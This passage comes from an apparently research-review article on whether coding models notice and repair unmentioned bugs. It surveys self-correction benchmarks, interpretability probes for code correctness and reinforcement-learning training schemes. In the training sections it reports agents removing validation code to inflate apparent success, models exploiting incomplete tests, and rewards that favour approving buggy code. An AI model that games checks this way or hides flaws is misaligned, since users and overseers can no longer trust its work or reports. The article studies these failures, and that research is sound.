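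The Foresight-SWE results also give this reply some support, since the agents that searched harder for problems also broke more of the work they had been asked to do. An agent that repaired every suspected bug would cause a lot of damage if its suspicions were no more accurate than those of the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test.

But the reply doesn't justify most of the failures in Foresight-SWE. A user who asks for two steps in a library to be reordered is also asking for the library to keep working with the functions that people already pass to it. Adding `tuple()` to a line that the agent is rewriting anyway is part of that job. So is fixing a bug from an earlier request that makes the current one fail. The reply is stronger for bugs unrelated to the task.

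Keeping to the request is a better reason to leave other code alone than to say nothing about a possible bug. A sentence in the final message changes no code, and the user can ignore it. An agent that reported every faint suspicion would become a nuisance, as OpenAI's researchers feared with their code reviewer, but reading a warning about a likely and serious bug takes the user little effort. An agent making the Pytest change could have kept to the request and still told the contributor that it had not checked environments made with conda.

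## Errors that models register but do not correct

When a coding agent neither repairs nor mentions a bug, its output usually doesn't show whether it detected the bug, though the models in Gomez's experiment left some evidence in their reasoning and code comments. Some researchers test for detection by moving an error to a different place and checking whether the model then corrects it. Others look for signs of the error in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token.

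### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In one of the simplest tasks, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In the external condition, the user's message also states that the answer is 3. In the internal condition, Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's answer and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's mistake, but when the mistake is in its own answer, it stops writing without correcting it.

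Tsui measures accuracy as the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the mistake, and defines the blind spot as

*1 − accuracy with the mistake in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's message.*

On the simplest tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the mistakes in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own answer. Its blind spot there is 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. (If a model never recovers from the user's mistakes, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.)

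Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This figure is the relative drop in recovery rate from the user's errors to the model's own, not the share of its own errors that a model leaves uncorrected. For example, a model with a blind spot of 64.5% that recovers from 80% of the user's errors recovers from about 28% of its own.

None of these tasks involves code. The main test has 286 trivial questions about numbers and letters, 1,313 maths word problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes from language models. Tsui also tested models on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, where the average blind spot was 62.8%. When tracking shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of the user's mistakes but only 9.6% of its own.

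Both conditions have rough counterparts in programming. A completion tool that continues a half-written function is close to the internal condition, because the flawed lines are part of the text it is extending. An agent that opens a user's file is closer to the external condition, but the external results probably overstate how often it would correct a bug there. When a user asks a question and states a wrong answer, the model has little to do except respond to that answer, whereas a request for a new feature gives it plenty of other work.

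The blind spot is also weak evidence of how often models could have caught the errors they really make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model might miss a user's error for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Still, most of these errors went uncorrected whether they appeared as the model's or the user's, so the large average blind spot for inserted errors shouldn't be applied to a model's own work.

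### "Wait" and reasoning models

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's answer, the blind spot fell by 89.3% on average, without further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have had what they needed to find and correct many of these mistakes.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On the word problems, the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of its own mistakes and 88.9% of the user's. But the 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. The table shows average accuracy across the main tasks for several non-reasoning models, with and without "Wait", and for their reasoning counterparts.

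| Non-reasoning model | Unaided | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Each Qwen3 row compares one model with its thinking mode off and on. The parameters are the same in both modes, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores in the second column.

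Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several popular instruction-tuning datasets, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", because people who write or rate examples prefer polished answers. In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of this second kind, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so they probably taught the model to recheck its work rather than how to do the calculations.

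Tsui also compared the activations of two small models in the internal and external conditions. The average difference between the conditions gives a direction that represents whose turn contains the mistake. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processed its own mistake made corrections more frequent, whereas a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. Tsui computed the direction from the word problems, but subtracting it also increased corrections on the other tasks. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

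### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own answers to reasoning problems without outside information about whether the answers were right. The answers did not improve, and some got worse. Earlier studies that reported success had often used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

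In 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that the models they tested could not find reasoning errors but could correct them once told where the errors were. Patel and colleagues later saw something similar in code, where agents repaired most defects that somebody described to them.

In Huang and colleagues' study, models fail after being asked to review their work, whereas in Tsui's they need only a nudge. Much of the difference probably comes from the errors. Many of those inserted in Tsui's study are mistakes that the model would seldom make itself, such as 1 + 1 = 3, while Huang and colleagues used the model's own failures. Tsui's results on natural errors are pessimistic too.

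The biggest change since 2023 is that developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. Reasoning models now often do so while working on a problem. The general claim in the 2023 title is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics. It still describes a difficulty with mistakes that the model that made them also rates as correct. The same difficulty seemed to affect OpenAI's reviewer when it checked Codex's own code.

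### A feature for errors in code

A model can act on an error only if its activations reflect that error. Researchers can look for signs of this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They interpret each feature by examining the text that activates it most strongly.

In 2024, Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responds to errors in code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python function, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs in function calls. The feature became active without anyone asking the model about bugs.

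The researchers then strengthened the feature while the model read correct code, and the model predicted an error message that the code would not have produced. When they suppressed the feature on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. When they also added the symbol that marks a new line of input in a Python session, the model rewrote the code without the bug.

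The last result is easier to explain if the feature helps the model predict text than if it works as an alarm, since turning off an alarm shouldn't lead to a repair. After code with an error, a programming session usually continues with an error message, and a model that has registered the error can predict that message. Suppressing the feature makes the model continue as if the session contained no errors, and correct code fits such a session. On this reading, the model uses what it has registered about the bug to predict the text that follows, rather than to fix the code. The Codex paper's warning that a model may continue flawed code with more flawed code would then apply even to flaws that the model has registered.

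The evidence for this is a handful of examples. The researchers note that the rewriting depended on small details of the prompt, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) calls the experiments with this set of features qualitative. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, suggests that the "code error" label may fit only the strongest activations, in which case suppressing the feature would also affect other things. Most of the published examples also involve code that would crash. The `-=` in the running-balance function runs without an error but gives the wrong answer, and the feature's response to crashes doesn't show that it would respond to this kind of bug.

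### Probes of code correctness

Probes make silent errors easier to study. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as correctness, from a model's activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain information related to that property.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared models' activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same programming tasks. One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and the wrong solution checked the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one, and its stated confidence was no higher for the right one. A score computed from its activations ranked the right one first. Across four models, such scores identified correct programs better than token probabilities or stated confidence.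 This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between recognising a flawed summary and explaining the flaw. However, the test prompt told the model to consider how correct the code was, so the signal might have depended on that instruction.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, removed that prompt in some of their tests and showed the same four models only a task and a program. They subtracted the average activations for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones, then scored each program by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use common Python libraries, using this score to choose the correct program from four candidates succeeded 71–77% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random. So the activations can carry a usable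 signal of correctness even when nobody mentions correctness.

The direction that separates wrong attempts from correct solutions may partly reflect style and structure, since the two can differ in those as well as in the bug. To isolate the bug, the researchers planted one small fault in each correct solution, for example by changing `+` to `-`, and learned a direction from the resulting pairs. On BigCodeBench, this direction distinguished solutions with new planted bugs from the originals 83.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when used to choose among four independently written candidates, it was right only 19.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Directions learned from natural failures averaged 56.7% on the same test.

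On HumanEval, the gap was much smaller, with 47.6% for planted bugs and 52.8% for natural ones. Still, the BigCodeBench result is evidence against a single internal signal that marks all incorrect code. It also shows, inside the model, the same difference between planted and natural bugs that appeared in many of the benchmarks. A probe that detects flipped operators may not detect the mistakes that models make themselves.

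Other probes use activations from before the model writes any code, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. These probes can't show that a model detected a bug, because the bug doesn't exist yet. They may mostly measure how hard the task is.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, also used activations from this point, in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They report that one feature reliably predicts incorrect code, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, here 0.703, and recall, here 0.985. Because the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, calling every answer wrong would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.82. The feature therefore adds very little information beyond the model's overall failure rate.

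The researchers also tried to improve the code by strengthening a different feature, one that was active more often before correct answers. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At the model's normal success rate, it would fix about 28 programs and break about 44 on 1,000 problems. When they removed this feature's direction from the model, 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature's direction. The model therefore uses this direction, but it may need it to write any code, not just correct code, because without it the model often wrote only comments or nothing.

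### Sums that models compute but do not check

In arithmetic, researchers have traced a case where a model computes the right answer and still accepts a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four small models judge whether solutions to short word problems were valid. A correct solution might end "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." To create errors, the researchers put a wrong number in the sum, the final answer, or both.

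All four models could complete every sum correctly, and they were fairly good at judging solutions with only one wrong number. The weakest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, correctly judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in about 60% of pairs, and a version of it trained for mathematics did so in 99%. But all the models had great difficulty when the wrong number appeared twice, as in a solution that said that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore had 16 apples. Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 12% of these pairs right, and its usual mistake was to accept the wrong solution.

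The models mostly checked whether the two numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to a few attention heads, components that relate one token to earlier ones. These heads responded when the digits in the sum and the final answer agreed. When the researchers replaced the activations of six of them with activations from a solution where the numbers disagreed, the model became much better at rejecting the consistent error.

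A language model processes each token through a sequence of layers. The comparison took place in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in later ones, too late for the comparison to use it. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5 1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on consistent errors improved by around 81%, which they describe as effectively closing the gap.

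This is good evidence that a model can hold the information needed to reject an error without using it to do so. It also suggests why writing out a check helps. Once a model has written "13", the number is in the text, so the model can use it from the first layer onwards when computing every later token. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 judged circuit designs better when Mahmud had it reason before giving its verdict, though nobody has traced the mechanism in that case.

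The failure also resembles the card-game example in *Coding in a Bubble?*. In both studies, the models did better when the text contradicted itself than when it was consistently wrong. However, the arithmetic models were much smaller than those in the code study and had only single-digit sums to check. They were also asked directly about validity, so they failed to use the information even on request.

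### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a general explanation for Tsui's results. They treat an error in a model's own output as a small disturbance to the model's activations and ask whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model continues generating.

Let *h*ₜ be the activations at token *t*. The matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in *h*ₜ₋₁ alters *h*ₜ. Multiplying these matrices over *T* tokens gives a matrix *F* that maps the original disturbance to its effect at the end. The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If *F* is applied repeatedly, each application scales a disturbance by a factor of ρ in the long run. With ρ = 0.81, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53 after one, two and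 three applications. With ρ = 1.31, it grows to about 1.31, 1.72 and 2.25.

The central theorem states that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. A second theorem covers words such as "Wait". It measures a word's strength, κ, by the size of the change it makes to the activations relative to their total size, and states that the word triggers correction exactly when

*κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).*

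Petrova and Vejsiu estimate κ at 0.243 for "Wait". With ρ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.026, so "Wait" easily passes it.

Both theorems rest on three stated assumptions. The first is that each step has a bounded effect on a disturbance. The second is that the activations at each token equal those at the previous token plus a smooth function of those activations and the earlier text. The third is that *F* has a single leading eigenvalue. The second is the most doubtful, because these models are transformers, in which residual connections run between layers at the same token and information passes between tokens mainly through attention.

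The proof also assumes a difference between the two kinds of error that Tsui's experiment was designed to remove. In the proof, the external error is a token in the prompt, while the internal one is a disturbance to the activations. In the experiment, both errors were the same text, and only the speaker changed.

Another problem with the explanation of "Wait" is that it uses ρ = 0.95, but the two non-reasoning text models in the paper's main comparison have measured values of 1.22 and 1.31. By the first theorem, any model with a blind spot must have a value of at least 1. In that range, Petrova and Vejsiu call their threshold vacuous and write that training must first lower ρ, yet "Wait" worked on Tsui's models without any training. In their proof of the threshold, they also first derive that κ must be smaller than the threshold for the disturbance to fade, and then conclude that it must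 be larger.

The reported results fit the first theorem: models without reinforcement learning had values of ρ above 1 and blind spots of 61–70%, while those with it had values below 1 and blind spots of 8–14%. But the two groups also had very different training data, which is Tsui's explanation for the difference. And even if a disturbance fades, the model may continue without correcting the error, leaving the wrong token in the text that readers see.

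### Whether the model uses the signal

The internal evidence suggests that a model may register a bug it doesn't repair. But a successful probe isn't enough to show that the model knew about the bug and ignored it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues warn that a probe can score highly on a property the model doesn't use. *From Brewing to Resolution* adds that a probe can succeed partly because it learns the task itself, which researchers can check by training the probe on arbitrary labels as a control.

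Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them, because it shows whether they affect the output. Changing the code error feature had an effect in a few examples, and the arithmetic study gives more convincing evidence of an effect. The results for code correctness in general are weaker. Tahimic and Cheng broke more programs than they would have fixed, and Miglani and colleagues got no dependable improvement from their signal. Even a successful intervention can mislead, since a large artificial change may produce behaviour that never occurs when the model runs normally. For example, copying activations from a late layer into an early one gives the model a route for information that it doesn't otherwise have.

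The most useful experiment on spontaneous repair would take these measurements while a model works on something else. Researchers could give a model the running-balance function with its wrong `-=`, have it write the remaining lines, and check whether a probe trained on other natural bugs can distinguish the activations at that operator from those at the correct one. They could then alter the signal the probe detects and see whether the model changes what it writes. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues came closest to this with prompts that don't mention correctness, but those prompts contain finished programs and give the model no other task.

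The effect of adding "Wait" is similarly ambiguous. The model may register its mistake as soon as it appears but fail to act on it, or it may register nothing until the added word leads it to recheck the answer. The accuracy figures would be the same in both cases. In the second, "Wait" works as a request to look again, much like Cuadron and Gupta's bare message that verification had failed. Somebody also has to decide when to add the word. The 89.3% figure comes only from wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one.

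Reasoning models write words like "Wait" without being prompted. Tsui found that such words were the most common way for several of these models to continue after a mistake in their own answer. The models may write them because they have detected the mistake. They may also have learned to double-check out of habit, in which case they would write "Wait" nearly as often after a correct answer and would detect a mistake only after checking again.

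## Training that rewards critique or repair

If reasoning models write "Wait" out of habit, they probably learned it in training, and training might also teach them to habitually repair flaws in code they are given. Such training could improve the code a model writes from a clean prompt (one with no flawed code in it), its critique on request, or its repair of given code without being asked. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others, and very few studies have measured unasked repair.

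### What a unit-test reward teaches

A unit-test reward is a training signal that depends on whether generated code passes automated tests. Most of the studies below use it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and training compares them with one another. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, give the calculation for an attempt with reward *R*:

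*advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to finish the running-balance function, which contains a wrong `-=`. Two attempts repair the flaw, and six copy it and check whether `balance < 0`. A test on `[1, 2]` exposes the flaw, so the repairs score 1 and the copies score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each repair gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each copy gets about −0.58. Training on many such prompts should make the model repair inherited flaws more often, even though no prompt mentions them.

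Now suppose the only test uses `[1, 2, -4]`, for which the flawed function happens to return the right answer. All eight attempts score 1, so every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce repair. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts copy the flaw and fail, because the group contains no repair to reinforce.

Even a good test gives only coarse feedback. Cao and He point out that every token in an attempt receives the same credit. Correcting the operator, compensating for it with `> 0` and discarding the given lines all receive a reward of 1. An attempt that copies the flaw receives 0, even if it warns the user.

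Incomplete tests can let models earn full credit in training without solving the task, as Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They patched each training environment when a model exploited it. Across 20 experiments, this cut exploitation from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of new tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. A copied flaw might be harder to catch this way, because the code would look like an ordinary attempt. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) reports that in extended training runs, agents removed validation code to increase their apparent success.

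### Joint rewriting and completion

Training with unit tests often starts from a description of a problem, with no flawed code for the model to repair. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code with Potential Bugs*, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open code models, InCoder, CodeGen and StarCoder, to turn flawed partial programs into complete working ones. The models could treat the given lines as hints and rewrite them. The training data came from correct programs edited to change their behavior and from the models' own attempts. One version wrote the full program in a single pass, and the other refined it over several passes.

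The fine-tuned models passed the tests more often than earlier methods, including the remedies that Dinh and colleagues had tried without retraining the completion model. They handled both correct and buggy partial programs and largely preserved the original code, so they had not simply learned to treat all the code they were given as buggy.

This is the most direct evidence that training can produce spontaneous repair, at least in short programs. But the models are several generations old, and they learned from example answers rather than test rewards. The task also allowed them to rewrite the given lines in every case, so a model trained this way might still leave a flaw alone when a user asks only for the next few lines.

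### Rewards for a correct verdict

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with rewards for critique as well as working code. In 80% of the training examples, the model wrote code for a programming problem, and its reward was the share of tests the code passed. In the other 20%, it judged another model's solution to a problem as True or False, and earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers compared these models with versions trained on the same problems with test rewards alone.

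| Benchmark | 4B, tests only | 4B, with critique | 8B, tests only | 8B, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (short functions) | 84.9 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full (use of libraries) | 40.6 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 23.0 | 23.0 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (several languages) | 23.6 | 24.4 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

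The critique examples added 1.5 points on average for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one. The LiveCodeBench scores may be slightly high, because the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which saved version of the model to evaluate. All these figures are for code written from clean prompts.

The model improved less at writing code when verdicts made up more of its training. The smaller model averaged 47.2 when verdicts were 20% of its training, 46.2 at 50% and 44.5 at 100%, slightly below its 44.8 before training. Training a model to judge programs therefore doesn't automatically make it better at writing them.

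The training also did not make the model a dependable judge of its own finished work. Ruan and colleagues had the smaller model write ten solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and criticise each one 64 times, but choosing the solution with the most True verdicts did not improve the score. They suggest that critique training helps by making the model reason more thoroughly before it answers, and its reasoning did become longer. The model also beat the one trained only on tests by 4.0 points on logic puzzles, so it probably learned some general care in reasoning. The study did not test whether the model repairs flawed code that appears in a prompt.

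The labels may have discouraged the model from catching some bugs. A solution counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, a rule meant to keep good programs from failing because of slow tests. A program that passed 26 of 30 tests was therefore labeled True, and a model that spotted the bug behind the four failures would have lost its reward.

A reward can also favour approval more directly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training on short Python programs, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. The model receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "correct" about any program, even a buggy one. It receives *r* for a valid counterexample, which is an input that exposes a real bug, and nothing for an invalid one. If *r* is 1, giving a counterexample has a higher expected reward than approving the program only when the counterexample has more than a 30% chance of being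 valid. A model that suspects a bug but can't demonstrate it would get more reward by approving the code, so such training could suppress reports of flaws that the model has partly recognised.

### A critic trained beside the coder

In ExecuCritic, Cao and He train a coder and a critic together. Both use the same frozen model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that training can change. For each program the coder writes, the critic produces a short criticism and a probability that the program will pass its tests. Training rewards the critic for predicting the test result, scoring passing programs above failing ones, and naming the type of failure.

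The critic's scores then adjust the coder's advantages:

*adjusted advantage = A + α × ρ × S.*

Here *A* is the ordinary advantage from the tests, and *S* is the critic's score, normalised in the same way. ρ is the correlation between the critic's ranking of the eight attempts and their test results, and α is a fixed weight of 0.5. In the running-balance example, suppose the critic gives both repairs the same high score and all six copies the same low score. Then ρ is 1 and *S* equals *A*, so the advantages grow in size from 1.73 and −0.58 to about 2.60 and −0.87. If the critic's scores are unrelated to the results, ρ is near zero and the update is close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

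This protects the coder from a bad critic, but it also makes the critic's influence depend on the tests. When all eight attempts pass the weak test, they get the same reward, so the critic's scores can't correlate with it. Unless the software handles that case specially, the critic can't favour the repairs, even if it identifies `-=` as wrong. Its own training would also teach it to pass the copied flaw.

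On Qwen3-8B, ExecuCritic beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 3.2 to 3.7 points on each of six code-writing benchmarks, raising the average from 44.9% to 48.3%. It also resolved 18.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, compared with 14.6%. Some of the gain comes from using the critic after training, when it ranks new candidates and sends comments to the coder if the best ones fail. With only one round of candidates, the six-benchmark average was 46.9%.

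Cao and He also sorted the remaining errors on 250 contest-style problems by type. The percentages are shares of problems.

| Type of error | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ExecuCritic | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import or wrong library call | 9.7% | 6.4% | 34% |
| Runtime exception | 6.7% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Type or numerical precision | 7.6% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Boundary or index | 14.0% | 10.2% | 27% |
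| Timeout | 6.1% | 4.7% | 23% |
| Deep logic | 18.3% | 15.1% | 17% |
| Wrong result in a test | 16.8% | 13.9% | 17% |

The smallest reductions were for faulty logic and wrong results, the categories closest to a reversed sign in a balance. These reductions may not hold for the full benchmarks. ExecuCritic's error rates add up to 60.6%, so it must have solved at least 39% of the sample, but it solved only 34.1% and 28.8% of the two benchmarks the sample came from.

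The critic itself also improved. It scored a passing program above a failing one about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a critic that had only a prompt. The study found improvements in code written from clean prompts, critique on request and repair of described issues. None of these tests required the coder to deal with a flaw that the task didn't mention.

### Training on planted bugs

A more direct approach is to train agents on deliberately broken repositories. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant bugs in projects that train machine-learning models. They kept a set of changes only if it made the program crash or noticeably worsened its results, then tested each change separately to find which ones caused the problem. The repairing agent is told that it is debugging, but not what the bugs are, where they are or how many there are.

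The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to imitate successful repairs, most of them made by stronger models. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on progressively harder repositories. The table shows the share of 22 new repositories in which a model fixed every bug and restored the program's performance.

| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
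| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After imitation | 50.0% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |

With ten bugs, the small model beat Opus 5.5 by one repository, but it improved greatly on its own earlier score. After reinforcement learning, it also edited most of the files that contained bugs, whereas the version trained only by imitation edited fewer than half. So training can make a model better at finding and repairing undescribed bugs on request.

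The reward probably contributed to this. It depended on both the program's performance and the number of planted bugs the agent had fixed, as judged by a language model with a record of each bug. A reward based on performance alone would have missed many of the bugs. Across the repositories with ten bugs, Opus 5.5 restored an average of 92.2% of the original performance but fixed all ten in only 13.6% of the repositories.

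Bugs that the agent could not see in its own results remained harder for every model. In one case, the program's label numbers were off by one. Its score stayed at 0.953 on the validation data the agent could see but fell to 0.017 on the hidden test data. An agent that stops when the visible score looks good will leave such a bug in place.

Wu and colleagues also tested the trained model on other tasks. It resolved 33.0% of SWE-bench Lite issues, up from 24.3%, and its score on the clean prompts of LiveCodeBench rose from 69.3% to 71.3%. But a version trained only on easy repositories resolved 17.0% of the SWE-bench issues, fewer than before training. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, reinforcement learning raised repair rates by 7 to 20 points in the setup used for training, but the gains did not carry over to a different setup. A repair habit learned from debugging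 prompts may likewise not appear when the prompt asks for a new feature.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one model both to plant bugs and to repair them. If a fraction *s* of the repair attempts succeed, the reward for planting the bug is 1 − 1.8*s*, or −0.8 if all or none of them succeed. Planting a bug that a quarter of attempts fix therefore earns a reward of 0.55. Failed repairs can become the starting code for new tasks, which adds the model's own mistakes to the planted bugs.

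The planting role also weakens the project's tests so that they no longer expose the bug. This leaves broken code with passing tests, like code a developer might unknowingly hand to an agent. But the repairing role receives the missing tests as its instructions, so it doesn't have to detect that anything is wrong. The training added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that also describe the problem to be fixed. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses a similar division between a model that plants bugs and a student that repairs them, and also aims to improve repair of real reported issues.

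### Over-correction as a result of training

No published study seems to have measured how a model treats unmentioned flaws before and after training that rewards passing tests. The closest comparison is in *QiMeng-PRepair*, by Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), though their prompts ask for a repair. They had models plant bugs in correct programs and then trained the models to fix them, once with a reward for passing the tests and once with a reward that also depended on the size of the edit. A repair counts as small here if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

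| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python: all repairs | Python: small repairs | Verilog: all repairs | Verilog: small repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for tests and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the test reward alone, the model repaired more programs but rewrote much more of each one. A higher pass rate on flawed code therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at noticing flaws, because it may have learned to ignore the given code and solve the problem from scratch. That strategy also transferred poorly. After training on Python with only the test reward, the model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%.

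One function in the study should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version rounds halves toward zero but other numbers correctly. The model trained only on tests replaced the whole function with a version that still turns −14.5 into −14. The model trained to make small edits swapped the two rounding operations and changed nothing else.

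The penalty that made this difference was small. In the best setting, a correct repair lost at most 0.05 of its reward for a large edit, and only if at least 80% of the attempts in its group were correct. Normalisation magnifies such differences, so if all eight attempts pass, even a gap of 0.02 in reward produces advantages of ordinary size.

This could backfire when the tests miss an inherited flaw. Suppose all eight completions of the running-balance function pass the weak test, and the two repairs each change one more line than the six copies. With a penalty on edits, the copies receive a slightly higher reward, and the advantages from the first example change sign, to about −1.73 for each repair and 0.58 for each copy. Training would then teach the model to leave the flaw in place. Ke and colleagues avoided this by training only on programs that failed their tests, but in ordinary coding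 tasks, flawed code may pass its tests.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found that over-editing is also common in models they had not trained. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. For one bug with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, including input checks that no test required. Among 530 repairs with especially large edits, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. Changes to outputs or side effects do more harm because they can break other code that relied on the old behaviour. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary edits by about a third and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points.

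They then trained Qwen3-4B to make smaller repairs. A failed repair earned −0.2, while a successful one earned 0.1 minus the share of code it changed unnecessarily, so a successful repair with many unnecessary changes could score below a failure. On kinds of bug absent from training, this model passed the tests 78.2% of the time and changed 5.0% of the code unnecessarily, compared with 73.5% and 18.9% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Fine-tuning on examples of minimal repairs gave a pass rate of 93.2% on familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% on unfamiliar ones, and it nearly halved the model's LiveCodeBench score. Joint rewriting and completion could have a similar weakness, since Wang and colleagues also trained on examples and relied partly on planted changes.

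Training can penalise a repair for breaking working code rather than for being large. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a repair receives no reward if it fails any test that the original program passed. The model never sees these tests, so it can't tailor its edits to them. The rule would allow a large but harmless rewrite, and it protects only behaviour that the tests check.

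In all these repair experiments, the given program contained a bug. The experiments measure how much correct code a model changes while fixing a bug, but not how often it "repairs" a program that was already correct. To teach spontaneous repair safely, developers would also need training tasks in which the code looks odd but is intended, with tests that fail if the model changes it.
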